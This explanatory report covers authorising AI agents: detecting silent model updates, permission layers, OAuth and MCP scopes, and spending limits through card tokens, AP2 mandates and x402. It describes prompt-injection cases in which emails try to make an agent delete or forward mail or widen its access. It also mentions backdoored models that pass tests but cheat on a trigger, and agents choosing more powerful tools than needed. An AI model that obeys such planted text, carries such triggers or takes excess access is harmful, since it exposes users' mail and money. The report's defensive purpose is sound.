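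*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change even behind a model name that includes a date, although such names should be more reliable. In May 2026, a measurement averaged 1.18 across eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o. In June, the same test gave 0 in all eight runs. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they had no confirmation from the supplier, and this is one case.

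Announced upgrades can also reverse a model's behaviour. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Claude models preserved the small tests that programmers write inside Python code. Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A customer who relied on Haiku 3's perfect record would have been wrong about Haiku 3.5.

Ratings are slow to reflect an update that makes an agent worse. If an agent with 98 good ratings and 2 bad ones began failing half of its jobs after an update, it would do 18 more jobs before its score fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

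### Signed records of an agent's configuration

On the forum thread about ERC-8004, the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it runs on. The reply was that services that need a particular model can design a validation check for it, and others can rely on reputation. But if the model can change without notice, services that rely on reputation need that check too.

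Hu and colleagues propose to "bind" an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They would add continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown, because their wider aim is to constrain agents so tightly that nobody needs to trust them. The reset would mainly make reputation more reliable rather than replace it, because each record would describe only one configuration.

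*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes how such a binding could work. The operator computes a digest from the model weights, instructions, tool permissions and local safety rules. The identity record links this digest to the agent's program and to a responsible user. When the agent starts, it proves that its loaded program and configuration match the record. After an approved change, the operator would register a new version, so the record would have a history.

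*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured what similar checks can catch. Before the agent acts, the system compares its model, web-search tool and instructions with approved versions.

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing the tool with a malicious version | 81% | 100% |
| Replacing the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |

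The perfect results are unsurprising, because each attack changed what the system compares. The check would not detect prompt injection, which leaves all three things it compares unchanged.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that computing a digest took only about 5 millionths of a second for 10 tools and 52 millionths for 100. It is harder to verify that the digest describes what is actually running, because many agents use a model on a supplier's computers, where neither Maya nor the rental site can inspect the weights.

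A security chip in the supplier's computer could help by recording digests of the software the machine loads as it starts, then later signing them with its own key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested a way to make that signature also cover an agent's result and a fresh random number from whoever is checking, so that an attacker could not substitute a different result and keep a valid signature. The test used a simulated start-up, an invented result and a stand-in for the model, so it showed only that the signing method works. Even a working version would prove only which machine signed the result and what software it had loaded at start-up, not that the result was correct.

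Without a chip, an outsider can try to identify a model by comparing its behaviour. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* sent 100 prompts repeatedly to each of nine models and compared the wording of the answers using two simple measures of similarity. These identified the models with an F1 score above 0.87, where 1 would mean no false matches and no misses. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) similarly compares a coding agent's actions, tool results and file changes. It treats a match as evidence for the supplier's claim about its model, but not as proof of which weights are running.

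### The costs of resetting a score

A strict digest changes if the operator corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions. If it also covers memory, it changes when the agent notes that Maya prefers ground-floor flats. A looser digest avoids these resets but could miss a false memory that an attacker has planted. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to announce "material" changes, such as capability upgrades, so that deployers can have their agents checked again, but someone still has to decide which changes are material.

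Frequent resets would prevent good agents from proving themselves. If an agent does five jobs a month, all of them well, and a monthly update resets its score, the score never rises above 6/7, or 0.86. Resets would also reward suppliers for hiding updates, since they would keep their scores while honest suppliers lost customers. Site owners therefore need an independent way to detect updates before they start resetting scores for the ones suppliers announce.

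Resets can also make reputation less effective at disciplining an agent. In the earlier example with a β of 0.95, honesty was worth $880 and theft $450. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that an update wipes the agent's score and, with it, nearly all of its business. The expected income from honesty falls to 44/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about $303, so theft pays more. Even a 5% chance would reduce it to about $451, almost the same as theft.

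An operator could also change one word of a badly rated agent's instructions to trigger a reset and erase its bad score, which is called whitewashing. A site can prevent this by giving the updated agent its old score or a newcomer's score, whichever is lower. The site can also keep proven fraud on the principal's record permanently and reset only the ratings of the agent's performance. Fraud would then still harm the principal's reputation after an update, but sites would no longer rely on the results of a model that has been replaced.

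*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes discarding earlier evidence about an agent and testing it again whenever its model changes. A customer could send the agent jobs with known answers, or an independent tester could run it on a public set of tasks and publish signed results. A test of 20 jobs would almost certainly expose an agent that now fails half the time, but one that fails a tenth of the time would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

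Testers would deposit a stake of their own, and a harmed customer would receive it if repeating the test showed that the tester had inflated the results. Mittal concedes that a tester and a supplier could still profit from colluding until customers had enough bad experiences to notice. Repeating tests also costs money, and some skills are expensive to test. Hu and colleagues add that researchers have trained models to behave well under evaluation and badly when they encounter a particular trigger, so a configuration could pass every honestly run test and still cheat customers.

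## Limiting what an agent can read and change

Even if her agent has a good record, Maya can't be sure how it will behave after tonight's update, so she also needs to limit what it can do. A permission layer is software outside the model that compares each attempted action with her rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to her.

### One search of Maya's mailbox

Suppose Maya asks the agent to find the airline's confirmation. A language model only produces text, so it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which other software carries out. The permission layer sits between the model and the mailbox:

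1. The agent attempts to search for messages that the airline has sent since 1 May. The layer intercepts the call before it reaches the mailbox provider.
2. The layer identifies the agent and looks up Maya's rules for searching mail. One of them allows searches for messages from the airline's address.
3. The layer compares the sender and date in the call with that rule and allows the search. If the agent had searched for letters from Maya's doctor, no rule would have matched and the layer would have blocked the call.
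4. The layer gets a token from the mailbox provider that covers reading mail and lasts five minutes. It attaches the token to the call and forwards both.
5. The layer passes the results to the agent and writes a log entry with the time, the agent, the call, the rule and the decision.

The agent should never hold a credential that works on the mailbox directly, because it could then bypass the layer that checks its calls. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that gives the agent only a session token, which the mailbox doesn't accept. Once a call passes the check, the layer replaces this token with Maya's real credential.

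Maya could instead write "never delete anything" in the agent's instructions, but that would be no more reliable than writing her budget there. The model might misunderstand her or obey a stranger's email. A program that compares an address with a rule gives the same answer every time, whatever an email says.

The layer has to check every call, because a single decision at the start would approve everything the agent did later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes this from complete mediation, an old principle of computer security. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent can see, but don't authorise each call unless someone adds that check. Without that check, an agent with a tool for sending mail could write anything to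 anyone.

### What a scope leaves out

The token in step 4 carries an OAuth scope, which is a label that the service's developers defined in advance. Suppose the agent needs Maya's passport scan and she grants it `files.read`. With that scope, the agent can't change her files, but it can read her tax returns as well as her passport. The scope also doesn't limit why the agent reads a file, whom it sends the contents to, or how many files it opens.

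*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this to how scopes work. A scope specifies a type of operation, such as reading a file or starting a transfer, but not details such as which file or which recipient. The service therefore can't distinguish an action that Maya's task requires from any other action under the same scope. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change.

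Scopes can also be hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues mapped the scopes of ten popular applications to the operations each scope allows. Gmail has 79 operations but only 10 scopes, while Slack has 247 operations and 84 scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one choice of scopes, and the names don't reliably show which scope is broader. For example, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it allows fewer kinds of operation.

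### A structured permission for the trip

Several additions to OAuth can carry more detail. Rich Authorization Requests, a standard from 2023, let an application send a structured description of the access it wants. The description has a type and can list actions, locations and kinds of data, along with any fields that the service defines. For Maya's trip, it might contain the following:

```
MAILBOX
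  For:          Maya
  Agent:        her trip agent
  Purpose:      find the airline's confirmation
  May:          search and read
  Only if:      sender is bookings@airline.example
                and date is 1 May or later
  At most:      5 messages
  May show to:  Maya only
  Expires:      in 24 hours

CALENDAR
  For:          Maya
  Agent:        her trip agent
  Purpose:      fit the trip around her plans
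  May:          read free and busy times in June
                add 1 entry
  May not:      change or delete existing entries
  Expires:      in 24 hours
```

The mailbox provider can check the sender, the date and the expiry time directly. To enforce the limit of five messages, someone has to keep count. The provider can't enforce "Maya only" because it doesn't see what the agent does with a message after reading it. The permission layer would have to enforce that limit by restricting the agent's other tools. No program can reliably check the purpose, but recording it helps Maya understand the request and helps an investigator later.

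Both sides also have to support the fields. If the provider offers only a general scope for reading mail, the permission layer has to hold a broad token and apply the finer limits itself. The agent still can't exceed those limits, but an attacker who broke into the layer could read the entire mailbox.

Token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, lets the layer swap one token for another. The layer could present Maya's token and the agent's own, and receive a token that works only at the mailbox, grants less access, and names both Maya and the agent. Naming both gives the provider a better log than a token in Maya's name alone would.

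A capability token carries its own conditions, and whoever presents it can do what it allows. Macaroons, a design from 2014, let the holder add conditions without contacting the issuer. Each macaroon has a tag t₀ that the provider calculated with a secret key. To add the condition c, such as "only messages from the airline", Maya's permission layer calculates

t₁ = H(t₀, c)

where H is a function that is impractical to reverse. It gives the agent the conditions and t₁ but keeps t₀. The provider repeats the calculation from its secret key and compares the tags. The agent could add more conditions in the same way, but to remove c it would need t₀, which it can't work out from t₁.

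The cryptography protects a limit once someone has chosen it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes systems that use a language model to choose the scope and then lock the choice into a token of this kind. If the model chooses too broad a scope, the token still grants it.

### How agents get access through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

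The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) build on OAuth. When Maya's agent first contacts a mailbox tool over the web, the tool refuses the request and points the agent's software to an authorisation server. The tool should also list the scopes the request needs. Maya approves access through the usual OAuth sign-in, and the server issues a token. The software has to name the tool the token is for, and each tool must reject tokens issued for other tools. A dishonest calendar tool therefore couldn't use the token it receives to read her mail.

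If the agent later tries to send a reply with a token that covers only reading, the tool should refuse and list the missing scope. The software then asks for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the latest revision clarified this rule, which suits agents that discover new needs during long tasks. But it also lets the agent's authority grow as the task proceeds. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this growth as a separate problem, because an agent can have permission for every call it makes and still hold access it has finished using.

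MCP's authorisation rules leave other gaps. Authorisation is optional, and tools that run on the agent's computer and communicate with it directly are supposed to take their credentials from that computer's settings instead. If a tool doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software should ask for every scope on the tool's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but this depends on the developer keeping it short. Tabata notes that the revision applies established OAuth practice to agents and doesn't introduce new authorisation concepts. A tool built on `files.read` is therefore just as imprecise when an agent uses it through MCP.

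### From Maya's words to a rule

Few people would write out the structured permission above for each errand. Maya is more likely to say "find my flight confirmation and put the trip in my calendar", and a person or a program has to turn that request into rules.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules but limits what it can change later. The model drafts the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any emails or web pages. For Maya, the rules might allow a search for mail from the airline and one new calendar entry. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way.

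As the agent works, the model proposes changes to the rules. Suppose the confirmation shows that Maya flies on 3 June. The model might now restrict the new calendar entry to that date. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new rules allow, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. A logic solver checks this by searching for a call that only the new rules would allow. The new date restriction passes. If an email tricks the model into adding permission to forward Maya's inbox, the solver finds such a call and the change needs approval.

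The solver compares the new rules with the old ones but doesn't check whether either matches what Maya meant. If the first draft lets the agent read every message, the solver will accept it as the starting point. Progent can ask a person to review the first draft, but it can also accept it automatically. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses a similar sequence for coding agents. A model predicts what a task will need before reading any of the project's files, then ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit for the whole task.

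The translation can allow too little or too much. If Maya booked through a travel agency, a rule that allows only messages from the airline's address will hide the confirmation from the agent. If the model allows any message with "booking" in the subject line, the agent can also read about her hospital appointment. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models made both kinds of error, leaving out permissions a task needed and granting sensitive ones it didn't. Making such a model more cautious would lead it to grant fewer unneeded permissions but leave out more of the needed ones.

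MiniScope avoids part of the problem by using arithmetic to choose scopes. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. The layer then picks the set of scopes that covers every call with the lowest total when the number of operations each scope allows is added up. For example, an agent might need to list Maya's events and read her calendar settings. One scope covers the first call and allows five operations, another covers the second and allows four, and a third covers both and allows seven. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would give a total of 5 + 4 = 9, so the layer picks the third scope.

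This count treats deleting a calendar as no worse than reading its name, although Zhu and colleagues note that developers can use other costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best set of scopes. Two sets could have the same cost but expose different information, and the count doesn't show which Maya would mind less.

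### What the tests found

To test MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave five models the planned calls and the list of scopes and asked each to choose the minimum scopes needed. The commercial models matched the solver's choice 70% to 83% of the time, and the openly available ones 20% to 34%. For requests that involved several applications, the models' choices allowed 1.12 to 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's.

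The solver was also much faster. These requests took an average of 4.91 seconds without protection, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, and 20.50 seconds when a language model chose the scopes. These times don't include waiting for a person's approval.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the ready-made connections to other services that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025. Six of these connections requested more access than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection listed only functions for reading mail but requested permissions that also allowed changing and deleting it.

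The MiniScope tests did not measure how many attacks the system stops. In one example from the paper, an email about a film night tells the agent to delete the message after replying. Deleting needs a new permission, so the user gets a prompt and can refuse. But if the email told the agent to send its reply to someone else, MiniScope would allow it because the agent already has permission to send mail.

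Progent's rules also cover the details of a tool call, such as the recipient. Shi and colleagues tested the rules against attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains hidden instructions. The agent and the model that wrote the rules were both GPT-4o.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
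| Rules drafted once from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Rules updated during the task, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first draft, which the model wrote before reading anything an attacker could influence. Only 6% of the later changes were expansions that needed approval. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without protection, though slightly fewer with some other models. An alternative that removed whole tools stopped fewer attacks and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it either blocked a tool completely or allowed every use of it.

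On a second set of tests, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones. Shi and colleagues measured task completion and attack success but not delay. The delay could be considerable, since a language model writes the rules and may revise them during the task.

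GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones often resist these attacks better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without protection and 0.5% with it. The relative improvement was similar to GPT-4o's, but an agent's owner would gain less from the protection.

*Beyond OAuth* reports even better results for a system that works out which specific operations a plain-language request implies. The system allowed every harmless task and blocked every hostile call, both on AgentDojo and on a separately developed agent called OpenClaw. The developers ran these tests themselves, and blocking every known attack doesn't show how the system would fare against someone who had studied its rules.

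### Whether people read the prompts

All of these systems sometimes have to ask Maya for approval, which protects her only if she thinks before answering. People who see many similar prompts tend to stop doing that, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. According to a blog post by Hyrax, Anthropic also ran a test that included dangerous commands, and its human testers stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this comparison to support making the automatic system the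 default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide. For instance, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

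Progent's 0% relied on a reviewer who examined every expansion and removed inappropriate rules. Given the findings above, Maya is unlikely to be so thorough while waiting to board a train. The 1.0% is a better guide to what she could expect, because it assumes that she approves everything.

Asking users for permission less often should help. MiniScope lets them approve a permission once, for a session or permanently, and groups similar operations under one approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. One simulated user, played by a language model, needed a quarter as many confirmations as when each operation had its own permission. But the simulated users never got tired of prompts, and permanent approval reduces prompts by leaving access open after the task ends.

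Asking the user to approve a whole plan may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of them probably just want the work done differently, but they do seem to read the plans. Maya could approve "search the airline's mail, check June in your calendar, add one entry" in a single step and get another prompt only if the agent proposed a change to the plan.

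The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task seemed, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. This suggests that Maya's agent could add a calendar entry without asking, since she can easily delete it, but should ask her before actions such as sending an email, which she can't take back.

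### When nobody knows what the task will need

Zhou and Zhang point out that agents often receive their authority before their plans are complete. Maya's agent, for example, might find partway through a task that it has to move her dentist's appointment.

Suppose Maya's trip might require any of ten extra permissions, such as moving that appointment or reading mail from a travel agency, and each has an independent 10% chance of being needed. If she grants none of them, the agent has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finishing without getting stuck. If she grants all ten, the agent always finishes, but it needs only one of them on average, and an attacker who took control of it could use any of the ten.

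A user can't rely on an agent to avoid tools it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time.

Granting permissions as the need arises adds an average of one question per trip, but the need usually arises from something the agent has just read. For example, the airline might email to say that a partner company now handles the booking and will send the ticket from its own address. A fraudster could send the same message. Shi and colleagues identify this as a basic difficulty, since genuine and hostile reasons for wider access reach the agent through the same channel. Progent can always refuse to widen access, in which case Maya may not get her ticket, or it can ask her, in which case she will probably say yes.

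*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that an agent's authority must be able to change during a task, and that more consequential changes should be treated more strictly. The layer would then have to judge the consequences of each change in advance. A seemingly minor change, such as letting the agent read mail from one more sender, could expose a code that opens Maya's account if that sender is her bank.

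## Limiting what an agent can spend

A payment is easier to check than an email because it has an amount that a program can compare with Maya's budget of $1,500. A card company can do this when it approves a charge. Alternatively, the seller and the payment companies can compare the charge with limits Maya has signed, or a blockchain account can block payments that exceed what she allowed. Each of these checks protects her only if she has chosen the right limits.

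### Why a limit on each purchase is not enough

Suppose Maya caps each purchase at $500, and an attacker who has taken over her agent tries to buy ten phones at $400 each. All ten purchases go through, and she owes $4,000. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, warns that a series of small purchases can achieve what a single large one could not. Maya can add further rules, as the table shows. Each row keeps the rules above it.

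| Rule added | Ten $400 phones today | Most the agent could spend in four full calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | All ten, $4,000 | All the credit on the card |
| $1,500 per calendar week | Three, $1,200 | $6,000 |
| $1,500 in total | Three, $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Only the airline and the rental site | None | $1,500, all of it to those two |

For the total, the software keeps a running sum S and allows a payment of a only if

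S + a ≤ 1,500.

After three phones, S is $1,200. A fourth would bring it to $1,600, so the software refuses.

The weekly limit suits ongoing spending, such as groceries, because a fixed total would eventually run out. But if the limit resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can buy three phones just before midnight and three just after, spending $2,400 within minutes. Limiting spending over the previous seven days prevents this, but the software then has to record the time of every payment. For a single trip, Maya would do better with a fixed total and an expiry date.

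The merchant list doesn't reduce the amount at risk, but it makes the money harder to steal. A thief has little use for a flight in Maya's name. The list gives less protection on the rental site, where anyone, including the thief, can offer a flat.

If an agent with a $1,500 limit has spent $900 and sends two $400 payments at the same moment, software that checks both before recording either will approve both, for a total of $1,700. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money as part of each approval. Two agents with separate $1,500 limits can together spend $3,000 unless they draw on one shared budget.

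### A card number for one agent

A card token is a number that stands in for a real card number. Visa (2026) describes tying a token to a specific agent and use, and letting the user set spending limits, restrictions on merchant types and approval requirements.

When the rental site charges $640 to such a token, its payment processor sends the card network the token, the amount and the site's identity. The network looks up the real card and the agent that the token belongs to. It can then apply four checks before Maya's bank makes its usual checks for credit and fraud:

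- The amount has to fit both the limit per purchase and what remains of the total.
- The merchant, or its category, has to be on Maya's list.
- The agent must not have made more charges in the period than she allows.
- The token must not have expired.

A request for approval normally names the seller and its category but doesn't list the goods. If Maya restricted her agent to supermarkets, it could still buy $400 of gift cards, which are easy to resell. The request also wouldn't show whether the $640 was for the flat she wanted or the one next door.

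Some banks let customers create virtual cards, which are extra card numbers with their own spending limits. Maya could give one to any agent without waiting for the agent's supplier to reach an agreement with a card network. An ordinary virtual card isn't tied to the agent, though, so anyone who copied the number could spend up to its limit.

### What Visa and OpenAI have launched

OpenAI first tried selling through ChatGPT in 2025 with Instant Checkout. Its payment tokens were valid only for specific amounts and merchants, according to TechRadar's *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with a single click*. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that merchants disliked the 4% fee, the process was prone to errors, and OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026.

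In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's agents would be able to pay with Visa cards within limits set by the user. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa would handle fraud detection, disputed charges and refunds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, the arrangement could in principle reach more than 175 million merchant locations, but the companies gave no launch date or price, and Visa warned on its product page that the final version might lack some of the features.

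On 13 November, OpenAI began to release ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues a token, with its own number, security code and expiry date, only after this approval. The agent and the merchant never receive the real card number.

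OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) confirms that every purchase needs this check. So Wallet doesn't yet let a user set a budget and leave the agent to spend it. OpenAI plans to add limits on amounts, categories and time periods after the first release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* notes that Wallet doesn't accept virtual cards at launch, so Maya can't set a budget by adding one with a $1,500 limit.

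Approving each purchase protects users well if they read the screen. A hijacked agent couldn't buy anything without Maya's fingerprint, but it could put the wrong flat in the basket. Given how readily people approve other prompts from agents, she might approve the purchase on a busy day without noticing. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, expects people to approve most purchases at first. He told Ortutay and Sweet that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

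Shops have spent years blocking automated purchases, and Pogorelec reports that their fraud filters may still decline one that the user has approved. OpenAI has published instructions for shops and is working with four fraud-prevention companies to reduce these refusals.

It is hard to judge how widely people use agent payments. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, but only adult Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible card can use Wallet. The largest figure for agent payments is for Alipay's AI Pay in China, which handled 120 million transactions in one week, according to reports cited by Thoughtworks. People made those purchases in conversation with an assistant, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents paid without supervision.

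### Signed limits in Google's payment protocol

A standing card token may permit a purchase that the user's latest instruction forbids. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent can still use checkout because of an approval given weeks earlier, so the shop receives a valid token and completes the sale. Only the agent's supplier has a record of the instruction not to buy.

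The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties a payment to a particular task using mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what conditions. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one kind of mandate for the goods and another for the money. Each can be "open", setting conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", approving a specific one. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, call them intent and cart mandates.

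Suppose Maya has shortlisted three flats and wants the agent to watch their prices and book the first one that drops below $650.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which lists the rental site and the three flats, and an open Payment Mandate, which sets a maximum of $650 and names her card.
2. A separate screen shows her both drafts. Ordinary software has to run this screen, because a language model might misdescribe what she is signing. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with her key. Each includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
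3. Two days later, one flat drops to $640. The rental site signs a checkout that states the flat, the dates and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the site's checkout, so neither works for a different basket.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her card details. That company checks the $640 against her limits and issues a token for this purchase.
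6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the rental site, which checks that the flat is one of the three and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The site and the processor each sign a receipt.

If Maya were present at step 4, she would see the $640 booking and sign the closed mandates herself, so no open mandates would be needed.

Dividing the checks between different parties limits what one dishonest party can do. A rental site that ignored her list of flats could sell her agent the wrong one, but it couldn't charge more than $650, because the credential provider checks the amount. The specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, but one safeguard still relies on the agent not presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent would ignore that rule, so the companies that check mandates need to record which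 ones they have already accepted.

AP2 can express most of the rules from the phone example, but not the weekly limit of $1,500. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on the amount, total budget, number and frequency of payments, payees and dates. The total budget never resets, so Maya would have to sign a new mandate each week. The budget rule requires someone to track earlier payments but does not specify who. If Maya allowed two cards from different providers, each provider would know only about its own payments, and the agent might be able to spend the full budget on both.

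The units could also cause trouble. The documentation defines the limit per purchase as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The example for the total budget also looks like dollars. If one company wrote a $650 limit as 65,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the limit would become $65,000.

The rules for goods can list merchants and products by identifier, so a user can limit her agent to "one of these three flats", but "any quiet flat near the beach" would need a new kind of rule. A merchant that isn't sure what the user wants can bring her back to confirm. The user may not have signed the mandate herself, because AP2 lets an approved agent supplier sign with its own key once she has consented. The other companies then rely on the supplier to report her consent truthfully.

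### Blockchain accounts that enforce limits

A smart account runs on a smart contract's code instead of relying on a single private key, so it can accept different keys for different purposes. Since an upgrade in May 2025, ordinary Ethereum accounts have also been able to use such code without changing their addresses, although the original key keeps full control.

Maya would keep the main key and give her agent a session key, a temporary key that the account accepts only within set limits. Two proposed Ethereum standards, ERC-7715 and ERC-7710, aim to make this work across different wallets and agents. ERC-7715 covers how software asks for a permission, and ERC-7710 covers how it uses one:

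1. The agent's software asks Maya's wallet for permission to spend up to 1,500 digital dollars by 10 June.
2. The wallet shows her the request, and she approves it with her main key.
3. To pay $640 for the flat, the agent sends the permission and the payment details to a contract called a delegation manager.
4. The manager checks that Maya granted the permission to this agent and that the payment meets its conditions. It then has her account make the payment, and the contract adds $640 to the running total.

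If the agent then tried to spend $900, the payment would fail because it would bring the total to $1,540. No company has to keep track of the total. The network processes transactions in a fixed order, so two payments that arrive together can't both use the same remaining money.

The protection depends on the contract's rules. ERC-7710 standardises how to use a permission but not which conditions it can contain, so one manager might support weekly limits and another might not. Limits on transfers also may not cover other ways to lose money. Digital-dollar contracts usually have an "approve" function, which lets another account withdraw money later. If the session key could call that function freely, an attacker with the key could approve a large withdrawal without making a transfer. It is safer to list the few functions the agent may call and block all others.

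### Paying for a web request with x402

Besides large purchases such as flights and flats, agents may make many tiny ones, such as a weather forecast or a page of search results. The x402 protocol puts the payment into the web request. Its name comes from 402, the reply code that the web's designers reserved for "Payment Required".

When Maya's agent requests a forecast, the weather service replies with code 402, a price of one cent and an address to pay. The agent's software signs a payment for that amount, usually in digital dollars, with a deadline and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using the payment twice. It then repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The service, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The service then returns the forecast, without requiring Maya to have an account.

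x402 has no budget of its own. If the agent signs with an ordinary account's key, the only firm limit is the balance, so Maya might keep $20 there. At one cent each, that pays for 2,000 requests. An agent stuck in a loop that made ten requests a second would spend it all in 200 seconds, and a limit of $500 per purchase would never come into play. Automatic top-ups would remove the protection that the small balance provides.

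The x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues collected for Anduin average about 2.9 million a week. Thoughtworks lists the card companies Visa, Mastercard and American Express among the 40 members of the x402 Foundation. x402 can also be combined with AP2, which includes sample code where a signed mandate authorises an x402 payment.

### Refunds, subscriptions and price changes

Suppose Maya's agent spends $620 on the flight and $640 on the flat. The host then cancels and refunds the $640. She has $880 of her budget left, but AP2's budget rule adds up approved payments and doesn't mention refunds. By that count the agent has only $240 left and can't book a replacement.

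Adding refunds back to the budget solves this, but a seller working with an attacker could then report refunds that never arrive, and the agent could keep paying. The software should therefore add a refund to the budget only once the money is back on Maya's card or in her account, which may take days. A limit on the number of purchases would also stop a faulty agent from repeatedly buying and returning the same thing.

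With a subscription, one small approval can lead to many payments. A $1 trial that renews at $40 a month costs $441 in the first year, though every charge is far below $500. In AP2, Maya could allow one payment a month, at most 12 payments, and no more than $40 each, which caps the cost at $480. But those rules apply to payments that the agent starts, and a gym that keeps her card details can charge her without the agent. According to Tyagi, Wallet shows the terms of recurring payments before approval, where available. Blocking the card token later would stop the charges, but Maya might still owe the gym money under her contract.

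A total limit can also cause harm while working as designed. If the trip's budget ran out just before a monthly insurance payment, the limit would block the payment and Maya could lose her cover.

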